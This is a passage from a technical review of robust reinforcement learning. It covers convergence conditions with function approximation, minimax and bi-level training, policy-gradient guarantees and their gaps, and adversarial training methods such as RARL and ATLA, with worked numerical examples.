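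In the two-state example, an averager would give A and B the same value, and the error would shrink by 1 per cent per pass regardless of the worst case. The least-squares fit diverged because it extrapolated, turning a target of −1.29 for B into a value of about −2.18. Neural networks extrapolate too, so the guarantee for averagers doesn't cover them. Averagers also scale badly, since a grid with ten cells along each of ten dimensions has ten billion cells.

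### Later conditions

Tamar and colleagues assumed that the algorithm knows the uncertainty set. Roy and colleagues drop this assumption and let the agent learn from a simulator whose probabilities it doesn't know. The agent then can't tell where its uncertainty set would run into negative probabilities, so it uses a proxy set that ignores this limit. If the proxy equals the true set, the 2013 condition is again enough. If it doesn't, their theorem also requires

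β² + γ²m² < 1/2

where m measures the mismatch between the two sets. Without terminal states β is at least γ, so the theorem covers only discount factors below about 0.71. Part of this restriction comes from a loose step in the proof. Applying the triangle inequality there would give the weaker requirement β + γm < 1. That would still be hard to meet in a large problem, because m is divided by the visiting share of the least visited state.

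Zhou and colleagues ask which uncertainty sets satisfy the 2013 condition. In the simplest version of their double-sampling set, the simulator draws two next states and the worst case moves a weight δ from the better draw to the worse one. The worse draw then has a weight of 0.5 + δ instead of 0.5, so no transition can become more than 1 + 2δ times as likely. The condition holds if γ(1 + 2δ) is below 1, which means

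δ < (1 − γ) / (2γ)

At a discount of 0.99, the radius δ must stay below about 0.005.

For f-divergence balls, such as KL balls, they prove that no radius is safe for every nominal model. For any radius, their Proposition 3 constructs a nominal model that breaks the condition. One transition in that model has a tiny probability α, and raising it to α/γ is enough to violate the condition. The divergence this requires shrinks to zero with α, so the altered model lies inside the ball when α is small enough. The violation can also be large. In a KL ball of radius 0.02, an event with probability one in a thousand can become about twelve times as likely.

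The proposition shows only that the condition fails, and learning may still converge. It also relies on choosing the nominal model after the radius. For a given nominal model with finitely many states, a small enough KL ball satisfies the condition, but the engineer would need to know the probability of the rarest transition to choose the radius.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a contraction without the 2013 condition for a second set, defined through the features themselves. For this set, the worst case equals the nominal average minus a penalty proportional to the size of the weights w. The radius must be below λ(1 − γ)/γ, where λ is at most 1 and approaches zero when some features nearly duplicate others. A discount of 0.99 therefore again caps the radius at about 0.01. Their sets make the worst case easier to estimate, but the discount factor still limits the radius.

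### Bellman completeness

If the approximator can represent the result of every update, fitting doesn't change that result. The robust update then remains a contraction, as it is with a table, and the values can't diverge. A class of functions is called Bellman complete if updating any function in the class gives another function in the class. This is a stronger condition than realisability, which only requires the class to contain the correct value function. The class in the two-state example is realisable, since w = 0 gives the correct values, but it isn't complete, because updating w = −1 gives A and B equal non-zero values, which no w can represent.

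A function class that is complete for ordinary updates can be incomplete for robust ones. Suppose each action leads to a state worth 1 with some probability p and otherwise to a state worth 0, and the approximator can represent any straight-line function of p. The ordinary update gives the straight line γp. With a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the worst case lowers p by 0.1 but can't take it below zero, so the robust update has a kink at p = 0.1, which no straight line can represent. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) describes this lack of closure in common function classes as a key difficulty for the field.

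Zhou and colleagues state that linear features stay complete under their double-sampling set if the nominal model is a linear MDP, one whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. The example above contradicts this. Its transition probabilities, p and 1 − p, are linear in p, but two draws from the simulator differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the worst case subtracts δ each time they differ. The robust update is therefore γ[p − 2δp(1 − p)], which is quadratic in p. With δ = 1/6, actions with p equal to 0, 0.5 and 1 get values of 0, 0.417 and 1 before discounting, which do not lie on a straight line. The published proof averages over the second draw and then treats the result as the same for every state and action, although the second draw depends on both. The paper's contraction results do not rely on the completeness claim.

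A larger network doesn't necessarily solve the problem. It can represent more of the updated value functions, but it must also represent the updates of the functions it adds.

### Guarantees for general classes and continuous states

Ghosh and colleagues avoid the need for a contraction by assuming completeness and a fixed number of steps H per episode. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, so errors can build up over H updates but can't feed back indefinitely. The agent learns only by acting in the nominal environment. After each episode, the algorithm keeps every value function that fits the data well enough, and for the next episode it follows the most optimistic one. The result covers KL, chi-square and total variation balls, with these assumptions:

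- The class of value functions is complete for the robust update.
- A second class of functions can represent the dual variables, such as the number λ that a KL ball requires for each state and action, to within a small error.
- The quantity that the algorithm minimises to find those variables is bounded.
- The worst case never leads to a state that the nominal model can't reach. For total variation balls this takes a further assumption, without which the number of samples may grow exponentially.

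Under these assumptions, and if the second class is exact, the total shortfall in robust value over K episodes grows roughly as H√(dK), so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K. Here d is the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of situations in which small errors on the earlier ones do not guarantee a small error on the next. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but d may be large for a flexible class.

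Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, keep the discounted, never-ending problem and place no limit on the discount factor or the size of the set. They trace the earlier trouble to a clash between two distances. The robust update shrinks the largest difference in any state, while the least-squares fit controls an average squared difference. Their method never applies the projected robust operator. It works with a finite list of transition models, such as an inventory simulator set to low, normal and peak demand, and the uncertainty set contains mixtures of them that may differ from state to state. To evaluate a policy, the algorithm repeats these steps:

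1. It fixes a rule for mixing the models in each state.
2. It estimates the policy's values under that fixed mixture, using samples from the models.
3. In each state, it shifts the mixture towards the models that give lower values.

The final estimate is a weighted average over the rounds. The second step is ordinary evaluation under a fixed model that the algorithm can sample, so the weights in the fit can match the model used in the update. The number of samples needed to get within ε of the robust value grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which is also the best possible rate for ordinary learning. With linear features, the approximation error is added to ε.

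The method of Li and colleagues assumes finitely many actions, models that vary continuously with the state, and a simulator that can run every model on the list. The last requirement is the main drawback. Zhou and colleagues sample only the nominal model, but an engineer with just one simulator and no adjustable settings can't use Li and colleagues' method. If the unknown is a physical quantity such as friction or wind, though, the engineer can often change it in the simulator. If that quantity varies continuously, the list can be a random sample of its values, and the resulting error shrinks with the square root of the list's length.

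### From linear features to trained networks

The contraction results of Tamar et al., Roy et al. and Zhou et al. hold for linear features that stay fixed during training. A neural network learns its features as it trains, so the projection keeps changing.

Other theorems cover nonlinear functions but assume idealised training. Zhou and colleagues analyse a finite class of functions of any shape for their double-sampling set, and assume that the algorithm finds the exact best fit in the class after every update. The final error then includes the class's worst departure from completeness divided by 1 − β, so a discount of 0.99 multiplies that departure by at least 100. Ghosh and colleagues argue that wide or deep networks can approximate the dual variables, which makes their second assumption plausible. But their algorithm must also find the most optimistic function that fits the data, and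 nobody knows how to do this efficiently for a neural network.

Roy and colleagues use gradient descent, which is closer to actual training. Their algorithm minimises the squared distance between a value function and its own projected robust update. They prove that it converges to a local minimum even for smooth nonlinear functions, given further assumptions, including that the uncertainty has the same shape and size at every state and action. Convergence to a local minimum is a weaker result because the error there may still be large. Tamar and colleagues had decided in 2013 not to pursue similar methods because little is known about the solutions these methods reach.

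None of these theorems covers the neural networks that researchers train in practice. Zhou and colleagues train their networks with a discount of 0.99 and a double-sampling radius of 1/6. That radius is about 33 times the one for which they prove a contraction, yet the resulting policies still withstand disturbances. For their feature-based uncertainty set, they replace the penalty on linear weights with a penalty on the network's weights, and acknowledge that the result may not correspond to any particular uncertainty set.

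Ordinary deep reinforcement learning has much the same gap between theory and practice. Roy and colleagues note that, even without robustness, most guarantees for this kind of learning cover only linear approximators. Optimising for the worst case removes the guarantee that linear features have when the data come from the agent's own policy. Neural networks never had that guarantee, so premise 3 describes a real way for robust training to fail but does not show that it fails more often than ordinary training.

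## Bi-level optimisation and the search for an equilibrium

According to premises 4 and 5, practical robust training has to solve a bi-level problem, and doing so is computationally demanding and unstable. Researchers also describe this training as a minimax problem, a leader–follower game or a search for a Nash equilibrium. The choice of formulation determines which gradient an algorithm needs and whether a solution exists.

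### Four descriptions of robust training

A bi-level problem has an outer variable x and an inner variable y, each with its own objective. In the standard form, given in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026), the task is to choose the x that minimises f(x, y*(x)), where y*(x) is the y that minimises a second function, g(x, y). For example, x may be the settings of a training algorithm and y the network weights that result from them.

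In a minimax problem, one level minimises the objective that the other maximises. The robust objective has this form, with the policy as the outer variable and the transition model as the inner one.

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it and responds. A leader who anticipates the response faces a bi-level problem. In robust training, the agent is the leader and the adversary is the follower.

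A Nash equilibrium has no order of moves. It is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing only its own. If x maximises f and y minimises it, the pair (x*, y*) is an equilibrium when, for every x and y,

f(x, y*) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x*, y)

Any such x* also solves the max-min problem, but a max-min problem can have a solution when no equilibrium exists. In the example of the hillside with two ledges, if the agent must always use the same ledge, the max-min value is 3.4, but no pair of choices is stable. If one ledge has more of the error, the agent prefers the other, and if both have the same error, the adversary prefers to move it all to the ledge in use. If the agent may toss a fair coin, which raises the worst case to 5.6, there is an equilibrium in which it does so and the adversary splits the error evenly, since neither can improve by changing its choice alone.

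An equilibrium is pure if each player makes one definite choice and mixed if players may randomise. Robust training needs only the leader's solution, so an algorithm that searches for a pure equilibrium does more than the objective requires.

### When the outer gradient is simple

In a general bi-level problem, changing x affects the outer objective directly and also through the inner solution. The chain rule gives

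gradient = ∂f/∂x + (dy*/dx)ᵀ · ∂f/∂y

with the derivatives of f taken at y = y*(x). The second term is the expensive one. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where a value function leads and its learned features follow, describes this term as the central challenge of bi-level optimisation. According to Qiu and colleagues, algorithms usually obtain it either from second derivatives of the inner objective or by differentiating through every step of the inner search.

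In a minimax problem, the second term is zero and doesn't have to be computed. If y* minimises the same f and lies inside the uncertainty set, f has no slope in y at that point. The worst transition model often lies on the edge of the set, where f still has a slope, but y* can only move along the edge, and f has no slope in that direction. This result is the envelope theorem, also known as Danskin's theorem. It requires an exact and unique inner solution and an uncertainty set that doesn't change with the policy. Under these conditions, the agent can find the worst model, treat it as fixed, and compute an ordinary policy gradient.

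In the example f(x, y) = y² − 2xy, the adversary picks y to minimise f, and the agent picks x to maximise that minimum. The worst case is y = x, so the robust value is −x², with slope −2x. The partial derivative of f with respect to x is −2y, which is also −2x at the worst case.

Suppose the inner search stops early, at y = x + e. The value is then too high by e², but the slope is wrong by 2e, so a value error of only 0.01 means a slope error of 0.2. An inner solution with a nearly correct return can therefore still give the agent an update in the wrong direction.

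The second term also comes back if the two objectives differ. For example, if the adversary is trained with an entropy bonus that isn't in the agent's objective, it no longer minimises the agent's return, so the simple gradient is not exact.

Ties cause a different problem. If the agent takes the left ledge with probability p, its worst-case reward is 7.8 − 4.4 × max(p, 1 − p), which rises with slope 4.4 up to p = 0.5 and then falls at the same rate. At the peak, every division of the error is equally bad, and there is no gradient. With a step size of 0.01, gradient ascent from p = 0.48 alternates between 0.48 and 0.524 indefinitely. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the valid directions at a tie are all the weighted averages of the gradients under the tied models. Such ties are common at robust optima, since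 improving the worst case tends to bring it level with the second worst.

### The double-loop policy gradient

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, turned the envelope idea into an algorithm, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2023. In terms of returns instead of their costs, each round works as follows:

1. The inner loop searches for a transition model that brings the current policy's return within a tolerance ε of its worst case.
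2. The algorithm computes the ordinary policy gradient under that model. For action a in state s, this is d(s) · q(s, a)/(1 − γ), where d(s) is the discounted share of time spent in s and q(s, a) is the return after taking a there.
3. It moves the action probabilities a short way along the gradient, then replaces them with the nearest valid probabilities.
4. It multiplies the tolerance by γ or less, so the next inner search has to be more accurate.

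The shrinking tolerance allows quick, rough policy updates at the start. Solving every inner problem exactly would take too much computation, while a fixed error could make the policy oscillate.

The inner loop can use robust value iteration or follow the gradient in the transition probabilities. The choice greatly affects the amount of computation. At γ = 0.95, a hundred rounds shrink the tolerance ε to about 0.6 per cent of its initial value. Value iteration shrinks its error by a factor of γ per pass, so each round needs about one more pass than the last. The bound on inner steps for the gradient version grows as 1/ε², so after a hundred rounds it is about 28,500 times its initial value. That bound is very loose, allowing at least 10¹⁵ steps with 10 states, 5 actions and a tolerance of 0.1.

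Wang, Ho and Petrik prove that the inner gradient search finds the worst case for convex rectangular sets. They state that the whole algorithm brings the policy within ε of the best robust policy after a number of outer steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many steps. The argument relies on gradient dominance, which bounds the loss in value by a multiple of the gradient's size, so that the gradient can vanish only at a global optimum. Because the robust return has kinks, they apply the argument to a smoothed version.

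The theorem covers only policies stored as tables, where the algorithm can change the action probabilities in one state without affecting the others. Gradient dominance depends on that freedom. A network shares its weights across states, so its gradient can vanish when improvements in some states would cause equal losses in others. For large problems, Wang, Ho and Petrik describe the worst-case model with a few parameters, using the exponential form of the worst case in a KL ball. This version had a much better worst-case return than ordinary policy gradient on an inventory problem. The global guarantee does not extend to it.

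### A gap in the guarantee

Wang, Ho and Petrik stated the theorem for any compact uncertainty set, provided the inner problem can be solved. Kitamura and colleagues disprove this with a counterexample that has three states, two actions and two transition models. Always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the other has a worst-case cost of 0.505. The second policy is nevertheless a strict local optimum, and gradient updates with small steps stay close to it forever. It has the same cost under both models. For each model, some small change to the policy would lower the cost under that model, but every small change raises the cost under at least one of them.

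They also prove that even approximate optimisation can be NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a finite list of models. Finding the worst model on a list is easy, so the hardness doesn't come from the inner minimisation alone.

Kitamura and colleagues recover gradient dominance when either the worst model is unique for every policy or a robust version of q(s, a) exists, as it does for (s, a)-rectangular sets. Whether gradient dominance holds for s-rectangular sets, the main target of the double-loop method, is an open question. It has therefore been established mainly in cases where dynamic programming already works.

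The correction also affects later work. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the double loop to other policy updates and claims a rate of 1/ε even for non-rectangular sets. This is hard to reconcile with the hardness result, because an algorithm that needed so few steps when the set is a list of models would solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

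### The price of the inner loop

If an inner step takes about as long as an outer step, running K inner steps per policy update makes training K + 1 times as long. With K = 200, a run that would otherwise take a day takes more than six months. Lin, Xue and colleagues (*A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2024) estimate that the double loop needs at least 1/ε² times as many updates to the transition model as a method that updates the policy and the model once each per round.

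Their single-loop method penalises the distance between the policy and a running average of its past values, and does the same for the adversary's transition model. With strong enough penalties, the problem at each step is concave for the agent and convex for the adversary, and the running averages move slowly towards a solution. Lin and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴. Their claim of global optimality for s-rectangular sets relies on the dominance result of Wang, Ho and Petrik, so it has the same gap.

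In small random problems, the single loop converged faster than the double loop in all eight tasks. On inventory problems with 200 to 500 states, using a parametric policy and a parametric worst-case model, it reached the double loop's final value between 2.4 and 15 times as fast. The comparison may favour the single loop, because the double loop's time includes all 15,000 of its updates, even if it reached that value earlier. Lin and colleagues attribute the double loop's oscillations to the inner search, which can change the model a great deal while the policy is fixed. They leave noisy gradients and function approximation, both of which neural network training involves, to future work.

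In deep learning, the follower usually learns faster than the leader, and the leader responds to the follower's latest state instead of its final solution. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* uses this approach. It takes less compute because there is no inner loop, but the envelope theorem then holds only to the extent that the follower stays near its optimum as the leader changes.

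### Why simultaneous updates can spiral outwards

The simplest single-loop method updates both players at once, each along its own gradient. It fails even for f(x, y) = xy, whose equilibrium is (0, 0). If the agent maximises over x, the adversary minimises over y, and the step size is 0.1, the updates are

x ← x + 0.1y and y ← y − 0.1x

with both right-hand sides using the old values. Each round multiplies x² + y² by exactly 1.01. After 100 rounds the distance from the equilibrium has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, and after 1,000 rounds by about 145. A smaller step slows the growth without reversing it.

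Each gradient points in a sensible direction for a fixed opponent, but the opponent is also changing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same point about learning agents in general. An agent faces an ordinary decision problem when its opponents are frozen, but not when all the agents learn at once.

Small changes to the update rule have large effects on this example:

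| Update rule, step 0.1 | Result on f(x, y) = xy |
|---|---|
| Both players move at once | Distance grows by 64% in 100 rounds |
| Players take turns | Distance stays within about 5% of where it began |
| Both look one step ahead, then move (extra-gradient) | Distance shrinks by 39% in 100 rounds |
| Inner problem solved exactly, y limited to −1 to 1 | x moves 0.1 per round until it is within 0.1 of zero |

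This function is a straight line in each variable, so the spiral has nothing to do with local optima.

### A linear system that loses stability

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested adversarial training on linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard setting in control engineering. Under the usual assumptions, every stationary point here is an equilibrium, so an algorithm that converges to one has solved the problem. The paper also used exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise as a cause of failure.

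One of their systems has a single number x as its state:

next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

The agent chooses u = −Kx to keep the cost x² + u² − 2.07w² low, and the adversary chooses w = −Lx to make it high. The last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances. At the equilibrium, K is about −5.50 and L is about 0.88.

If training starts at K = −4.6, the system looks safe, because without a disturbance the state shrinks to 63 per cent of its previous size at each step. But when the adversary improves L while K stays fixed, L keeps rising until the state grows without limit. With this K, the system amplifies disturbances so much that they raise the agent's cost by more than the adversary's penalty for applying them, so there is no finite worst case.

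A better starting point does not always help. At K = −6.6 the worst case exists, and the adversary's updates settle at L ≈ −2.56. If the agent then improves K against that fixed L, the system again becomes unstable, even with tiny steps. The adversary's penalty at this L is 13.6x², which is subtracted from the agent's cost, so the total cost per step is (1 + K² − 13.6)x². This is negative when K is between −3.55 and 3.55, and in that range the agent can lower its cost by letting the state grow.

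Zhang and colleagues propose a double loop that finds the adversary's best response after every small policy update, and a test of the initial policy based on the H-infinity norm. This norm measures the size of the system's weighted response relative to the size of the disturbance. A policy passes if its norm is below 1, so K = −6.6 passes with a norm of about 0.95, while K = −4.6 fails with about 1.33. They prove that if the initial policy passes, every later policy also passes and the double loop converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/N, where N is the number of policy updates.

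They then lowered the norm of the failing policy in small steps until it passed. From there, even single alternating updates converged. Simultaneous updates from policies that passed also worked in most of their tests. But some schemes with several adversary updates per agent update failed from such policies, so a longer inner loop is not necessarily safer unless it runs to the end. The repair also requires computing or estimating the norm, which is standard for linear systems but much harder for a walking robot controlled by a neural network.

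### What changes with neural networks

The classical theorems that guarantee a pure equilibrium require the objective to be concave in the agent's variables and convex in the adversary's. Neural networks break both conditions. Suppose two sets of weights both earn a high return, one by steering a robot to the left of an obstacle and the other by steering it to the right. Averaging the weights may send the robot straight into the obstacle, whereas with a concave objective the average would do at least as well as the worse of the two. Similarly, averaging the weights of two effective adversaries may produce an ineffective one, which a convex objective would rule out. A pure equilibrium may therefore not exist, and if one does, gradient methods can fail to find it.

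Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, illustrate the second difficulty with

f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

where the agent picks θ to maximise f, the adversary picks ω to minimise it, and both lie between −2 and 2. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), but both gradients also vanish wherever θω = 0.5. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that if θω starts above 0.5, gradient updates with very small steps end on that curve. They add that a start near the equilibrium leads to it, but their own proof contradicts this. It shows that θ² + ω² stays constant away from the boundary, so a nearby start leads to endless circling.

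Solving the inner loop exactly does not remove this trap. Whenever |θ| is at least 0.25, the adversary can bring f down to −0.25, so the robust value is flat there and rises to 0 only as θ approaches zero. An agent that starts at θ = 1 therefore still gets a gradient of exactly zero.

### Sampling instead of optimising

Kamalaruban and colleagues respond by aiming for a mixed equilibrium, in which each player has a probability distribution over whole networks. The average return is linear in each distribution, so the objective becomes concave for the agent and convex for the adversary. Such distributions are too large to store, and the algorithm instead approximates samples from them with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step. In each round it does the following:

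1. Starting from its current weights, each player takes K noisy gradient steps against the other's current weights.
2. It keeps a running average of the weights it passes through.
3. It moves its current weights part of the way to that average.

K starts at 1 and rises to 15. If the algorithm runs one round per simulator step, it averages about nine inner steps per round over a full run, so this method also needs the extra computation of an inner loop. It returns one network for each player, not a distribution. Kamalaruban and colleagues say they want more stable training, and they do not argue that mixed equilibria are better solutions.

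On the example function, they prove that two noisy steps from the curve θω = 0.5 lower the product θω on average. They interpret this as moving closer to the equilibrium at (0, 0), but the product is also zero at θ = 2 and ω = 0. Away from the boundary, the same two steps increase the average squared distance from (0, 0). The theorem therefore shows that noise helps the players leave the curve, but not where they go next.

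Kamalaruban and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated control tasks, including walking, hopping and balancing a pole. During training, the adversary controlled a tenth of each action, as in one of the action-robust settings of Tessler and colleagues. Kamalaruban and colleagues then changed the robot's mass or the friction and measured the return without an adversary. Over five training runs per task, their method was more robust than both ordinary gradient updates and an extra-gradient method. It also succeeded at balancing the pole, where the earlier method of Tessler and colleagues had failed. However, Kamalaruban and colleagues tuned their own method more extensively, trying 24 combinations of noise settings for it and six for each competitor.

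They also trained a single agent on the ordinary objective, with Langevin noise and no adversary. It did at least as well as agents trained on the robust objective with standard optimisers, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from the noise rather than from solving the game.

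## Training a second network as the adversary

The inner minimisation is itself a decision problem. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent acts as part of the environment, and a second program, the adversary, can interact with the combined system. At each step the adversary observes the state, chooses a disturbance, and receives a reward of −r when the agent receives r. Maximising the adversary's return minimises the agent's, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the worst case.

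Training a second network as the adversary avoids the obstacles that stop exact methods. The adversary learns from samples, so the designers don't have to write out transition probabilities. One network produces a disturbance for every state, whereas a KL ball requires a separate λ for each state and action. The uncertainty set is the set of disturbances the designers allow, such as forces up to a certain size. However, the search is no longer guaranteed to end at the true minimum.

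### Forces on a simulated body

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea in control theory that errors in a model act like extra forces. If a floor has more friction than the simulator assumes, the effect on a robot's foot is much like a force pushing against its motion. An agent that has learned to cope with such forces may then cope with friction or mass that differs from the simulator's, without engineers having to list every parameter that could be wrong.

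They tested this on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On a one-legged hopper, the adversary pushed the foot. On the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, it pushed the torso and both feet. Training alternated between two phases:

1. With the adversary fixed, both players act in the simulator, and the agent's policy improves on the reward r.
2. With the agent fixed, both players act again, and the adversary's policy improves on −r.

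The adversary learned some tactics that were not obvious. In the cart-pole balancing task, it pushed in the direction of motion when the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the agent could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On four of the five tasks, adversarial training gave a higher average return and less variation than the same algorithm without an adversary, even when they tested the policies without disturbance. The policies also lost less return when the mass or friction changed. The evidence for this robustness is experimental, because no formula relates a given force limit to the masses or frictions it covers. Because the adversary picks a new force at every step, it has much the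 same freedom as an adversary that chooses the dynamics from a rectangular uncertainty set.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) later found smaller gains in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, where they retrained the method on three of these tasks with ten random seeds. Without disturbances, its normalised return was 0.79 on the hopper, compared with 0.78 for ordinary training, 0.72 compared with 0.77 on the half-cheetah, and 0.84 compared with 0.85 on a two-legged walker. They then trained a new adversary against each finished policy. Adversarial training did better on the hopper, with 0.54 compared with 0.42, but made little difference on the half-cheetah (0.19 compared with 0.16) or the walker (0.34 compared with 0.36).

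### The state-adversarial decision process

An adversary can also falsify what the agent observes instead of acting on the robot's body. The standard model for this is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set B(s) of readings that the agent might receive in state s. This set is usually a small box of radius ε around the true state. At each step, the adversary picks a reading ŝ from B(s), and the agent chooses its action a after seeing only ŝ. The reward and the next state depend on a and the true state s. The transition model never changes, unlike in the robust decision processes of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui.

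Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, use this model to justify learning the attack. If the agent's policy π is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process in which its action is the reading ŝ, and the next state follows

P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) · P(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the agent's actions. With finitely many states, the best policy in this process is exactly the worst attack on π. The adversary doesn't need to see inside the agent's network, since it only needs to observe what happens after each reading.

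The agent's side is harder. When the adversary is fixed, the same reading can come from several true states, so the agent can't tell which one it is in and may do better by remembering past readings and actions. When the adversary instead applies forces to the body, fixing either player leaves the other with an ordinary decision process.

Zhang and colleagues show the difficulty in a small grid world with a goal and several traps, where the adversary can shift the agent's reported position by one square. Without interference, the agent reaches the goal. Under the worst attack, it repeatedly walks into a trap. Its policy is a table, so the failure isn't caused by a neural network. They then used a solver for partially observed problems to find a policy with eight memory states that almost cancels the attack. But that policy is a response to one fixed adversary, and a new adversary trained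 against it might find other weaknesses.

### Alternating training with learned adversaries

Solvers of that kind work only on small problems. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues train the agent and the adversary in turn, a method they call alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The adversary's network outputs a change to each number in the reading, and the algorithm clips the result to within ε of the true reading. Both learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Each gets one update per round, so the inner search never finishes.

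They evaluated each agent under six kinds of attack, including new adversaries trained against it. For every set-up they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives the average return without an attack and under the strongest attack they found.

| Task (numbers in each reading) | Ordinary PPO | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty |
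|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 3,167 / 636 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker (17) | 4,472 / 1,086 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Half-cheetah (17) | 7,117 / −660 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant (111) | 5,687 / −872 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Without memory, ATLA improved the worst result on every task but reduced the return in undisturbed conditions by 14 to 30 per cent. Adding memory recovered part of that loss on the walker and half-cheetah, and nearly all of it on the ant. Memory alone doesn't provide robustness, since the return of a half-cheetah agent trained with memory but no adversary fell to −886 under attack.

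ATLA was least effective on the ant, a four-legged robot with by far the most sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues got a score of 2,511 under attack by training with only a smoothness penalty, which discourages the policy from reacting strongly to small changes in its input. They conclude that such penalties work better in high dimensions. A simpler contributing cause may be that an adversary choosing 111 numbers at every step learns slowly, so the agent trains against a weak opponent.

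### A pessimistic agent that only solves the minimisation

*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) uses a second agent that never disturbs the first. It starts from Wang and Zou's contamination set, in which an arbitrary distribution replaces the nominal model with probability R, but restricts that distribution to next states the simulator can reach from the current state with a single action. In the earlier example with states worth 10, 6 and 0, adding an unreachable state worth −50 lowered the worst-case average from 6.66 to 1.66. With the restricted set, the average stays at 6.66.

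The algorithm still has to find the worst reachable state, and this is the pessimistic agent's job. Each round goes as follows:

1. The robust agent acts in state s, and the simulator returns a reward r and a next state s′.
2. From the same state s, the pessimistic agent takes its own action and reaches a state x′.
3. The robust agent's value estimate for s and its action moves towards r + γ[(1 − R)·V(s′) + R·V(x′)].
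4. The pessimistic agent learns from its own step, with the sign of the reward reversed.

Both agents start the next round from s′. If the pessimistic agent followed its own path instead, it would soon fail and end the episode, so it would explore very little.

The update in step 3 contains no minimisation, but it isn't quite the one Hwang and Hong set out to compute, because the pessimistic agent chooses an action rather than a next state. In the hillside example, suppose a safe crossing leads to a state worth 10, a slip to one worth −100 and the detour to one worth 6. The ledge is worth 7.8 on average, so with R at 10 per cent its true worst case is 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × (−100) = −2.98. The pessimistic agent can't choose to slip, and its worst action on average is the detour, so the update gives 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.62. When outcomes are random, the method therefore solves something close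 to the action-robust problem of Tessler and colleagues, in which an adversary's action sometimes replaces the agent's.

A second mismatch is that the pessimistic agent learns to reach states from which it would itself do the most harm, while the update requires states from which the robust agent would do badly.

In a grid world with a cliff, ordinary Q-learning took the shortest path, along the cliff's edge, while both of Hwang and Hong's tabular methods kept away from the edge. With neural networks, their method beat ordinary training in some tests with disturbed actions or altered physical parameters, but ordinary training could do better when nothing changed.

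Hwang and Hong also replaced the trained pessimistic agent with one that picks a reachable state at random, and the robust agent did about as well. They take this as a sign that their uncertainty set works even when the minimisation is poor. The result also suggests that training the second agent contributed little in those experiments.

### What the second network costs

In Hwang and Hong's timings, adding the pessimistic agent lengthened training from 3.2 to 7.9 hours on the walker, from 4.7 to 7.5 on the hopper and from 4.0 to 7.5 on the half-cheetah. They note that the two agents could train in parallel, which would shorten training time but not reduce the total computation.

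Alternating training also takes more simulator steps. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary PPO for 2 million steps and ATLA for 5 million on three of their tasks, though they ran both for 10 million on the ant. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* why the two players can't easily share experience. The agent and the adversary each have to learn from the other's current behaviour. Off-policy algorithms save simulator time by reusing old experience, but here that experience was collected against an opponent that has since changed.

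ATLA also adds two learning rates for the adversary and an entropy bonus that keeps its choices random enough for it to explore. The best learning rate for the adversary's policy varied a thousandfold across tasks and versions, from 0.00001 to 0.01, while the best rate for the agent's policy varied twentyfold.

Zhang and colleagues write that training with an adversary "does reliably converge" in all four environments. Progress was uneven, though. On the walker, the return under one strong attack was 1,744 after 40 per cent of training, 739 after 60 per cent and 3,239 at the end. The return without an attack also dropped in the middle, so part of the unevenness may be the usual noise of reinforcement learning. This unevenness is still much milder than the failures that Zhang, Hu and Başar found in linear systems.

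The size of the adversary's action space is a more basic obstacle. In ATLA, the adversary has to choose the whole reading that the agent receives at every step. An agent for Atari video games typically receives four 84 × 84 images at a time, so the adversary would have to choose 28,224 numbers, while the agent chooses one of at most 18 actions.

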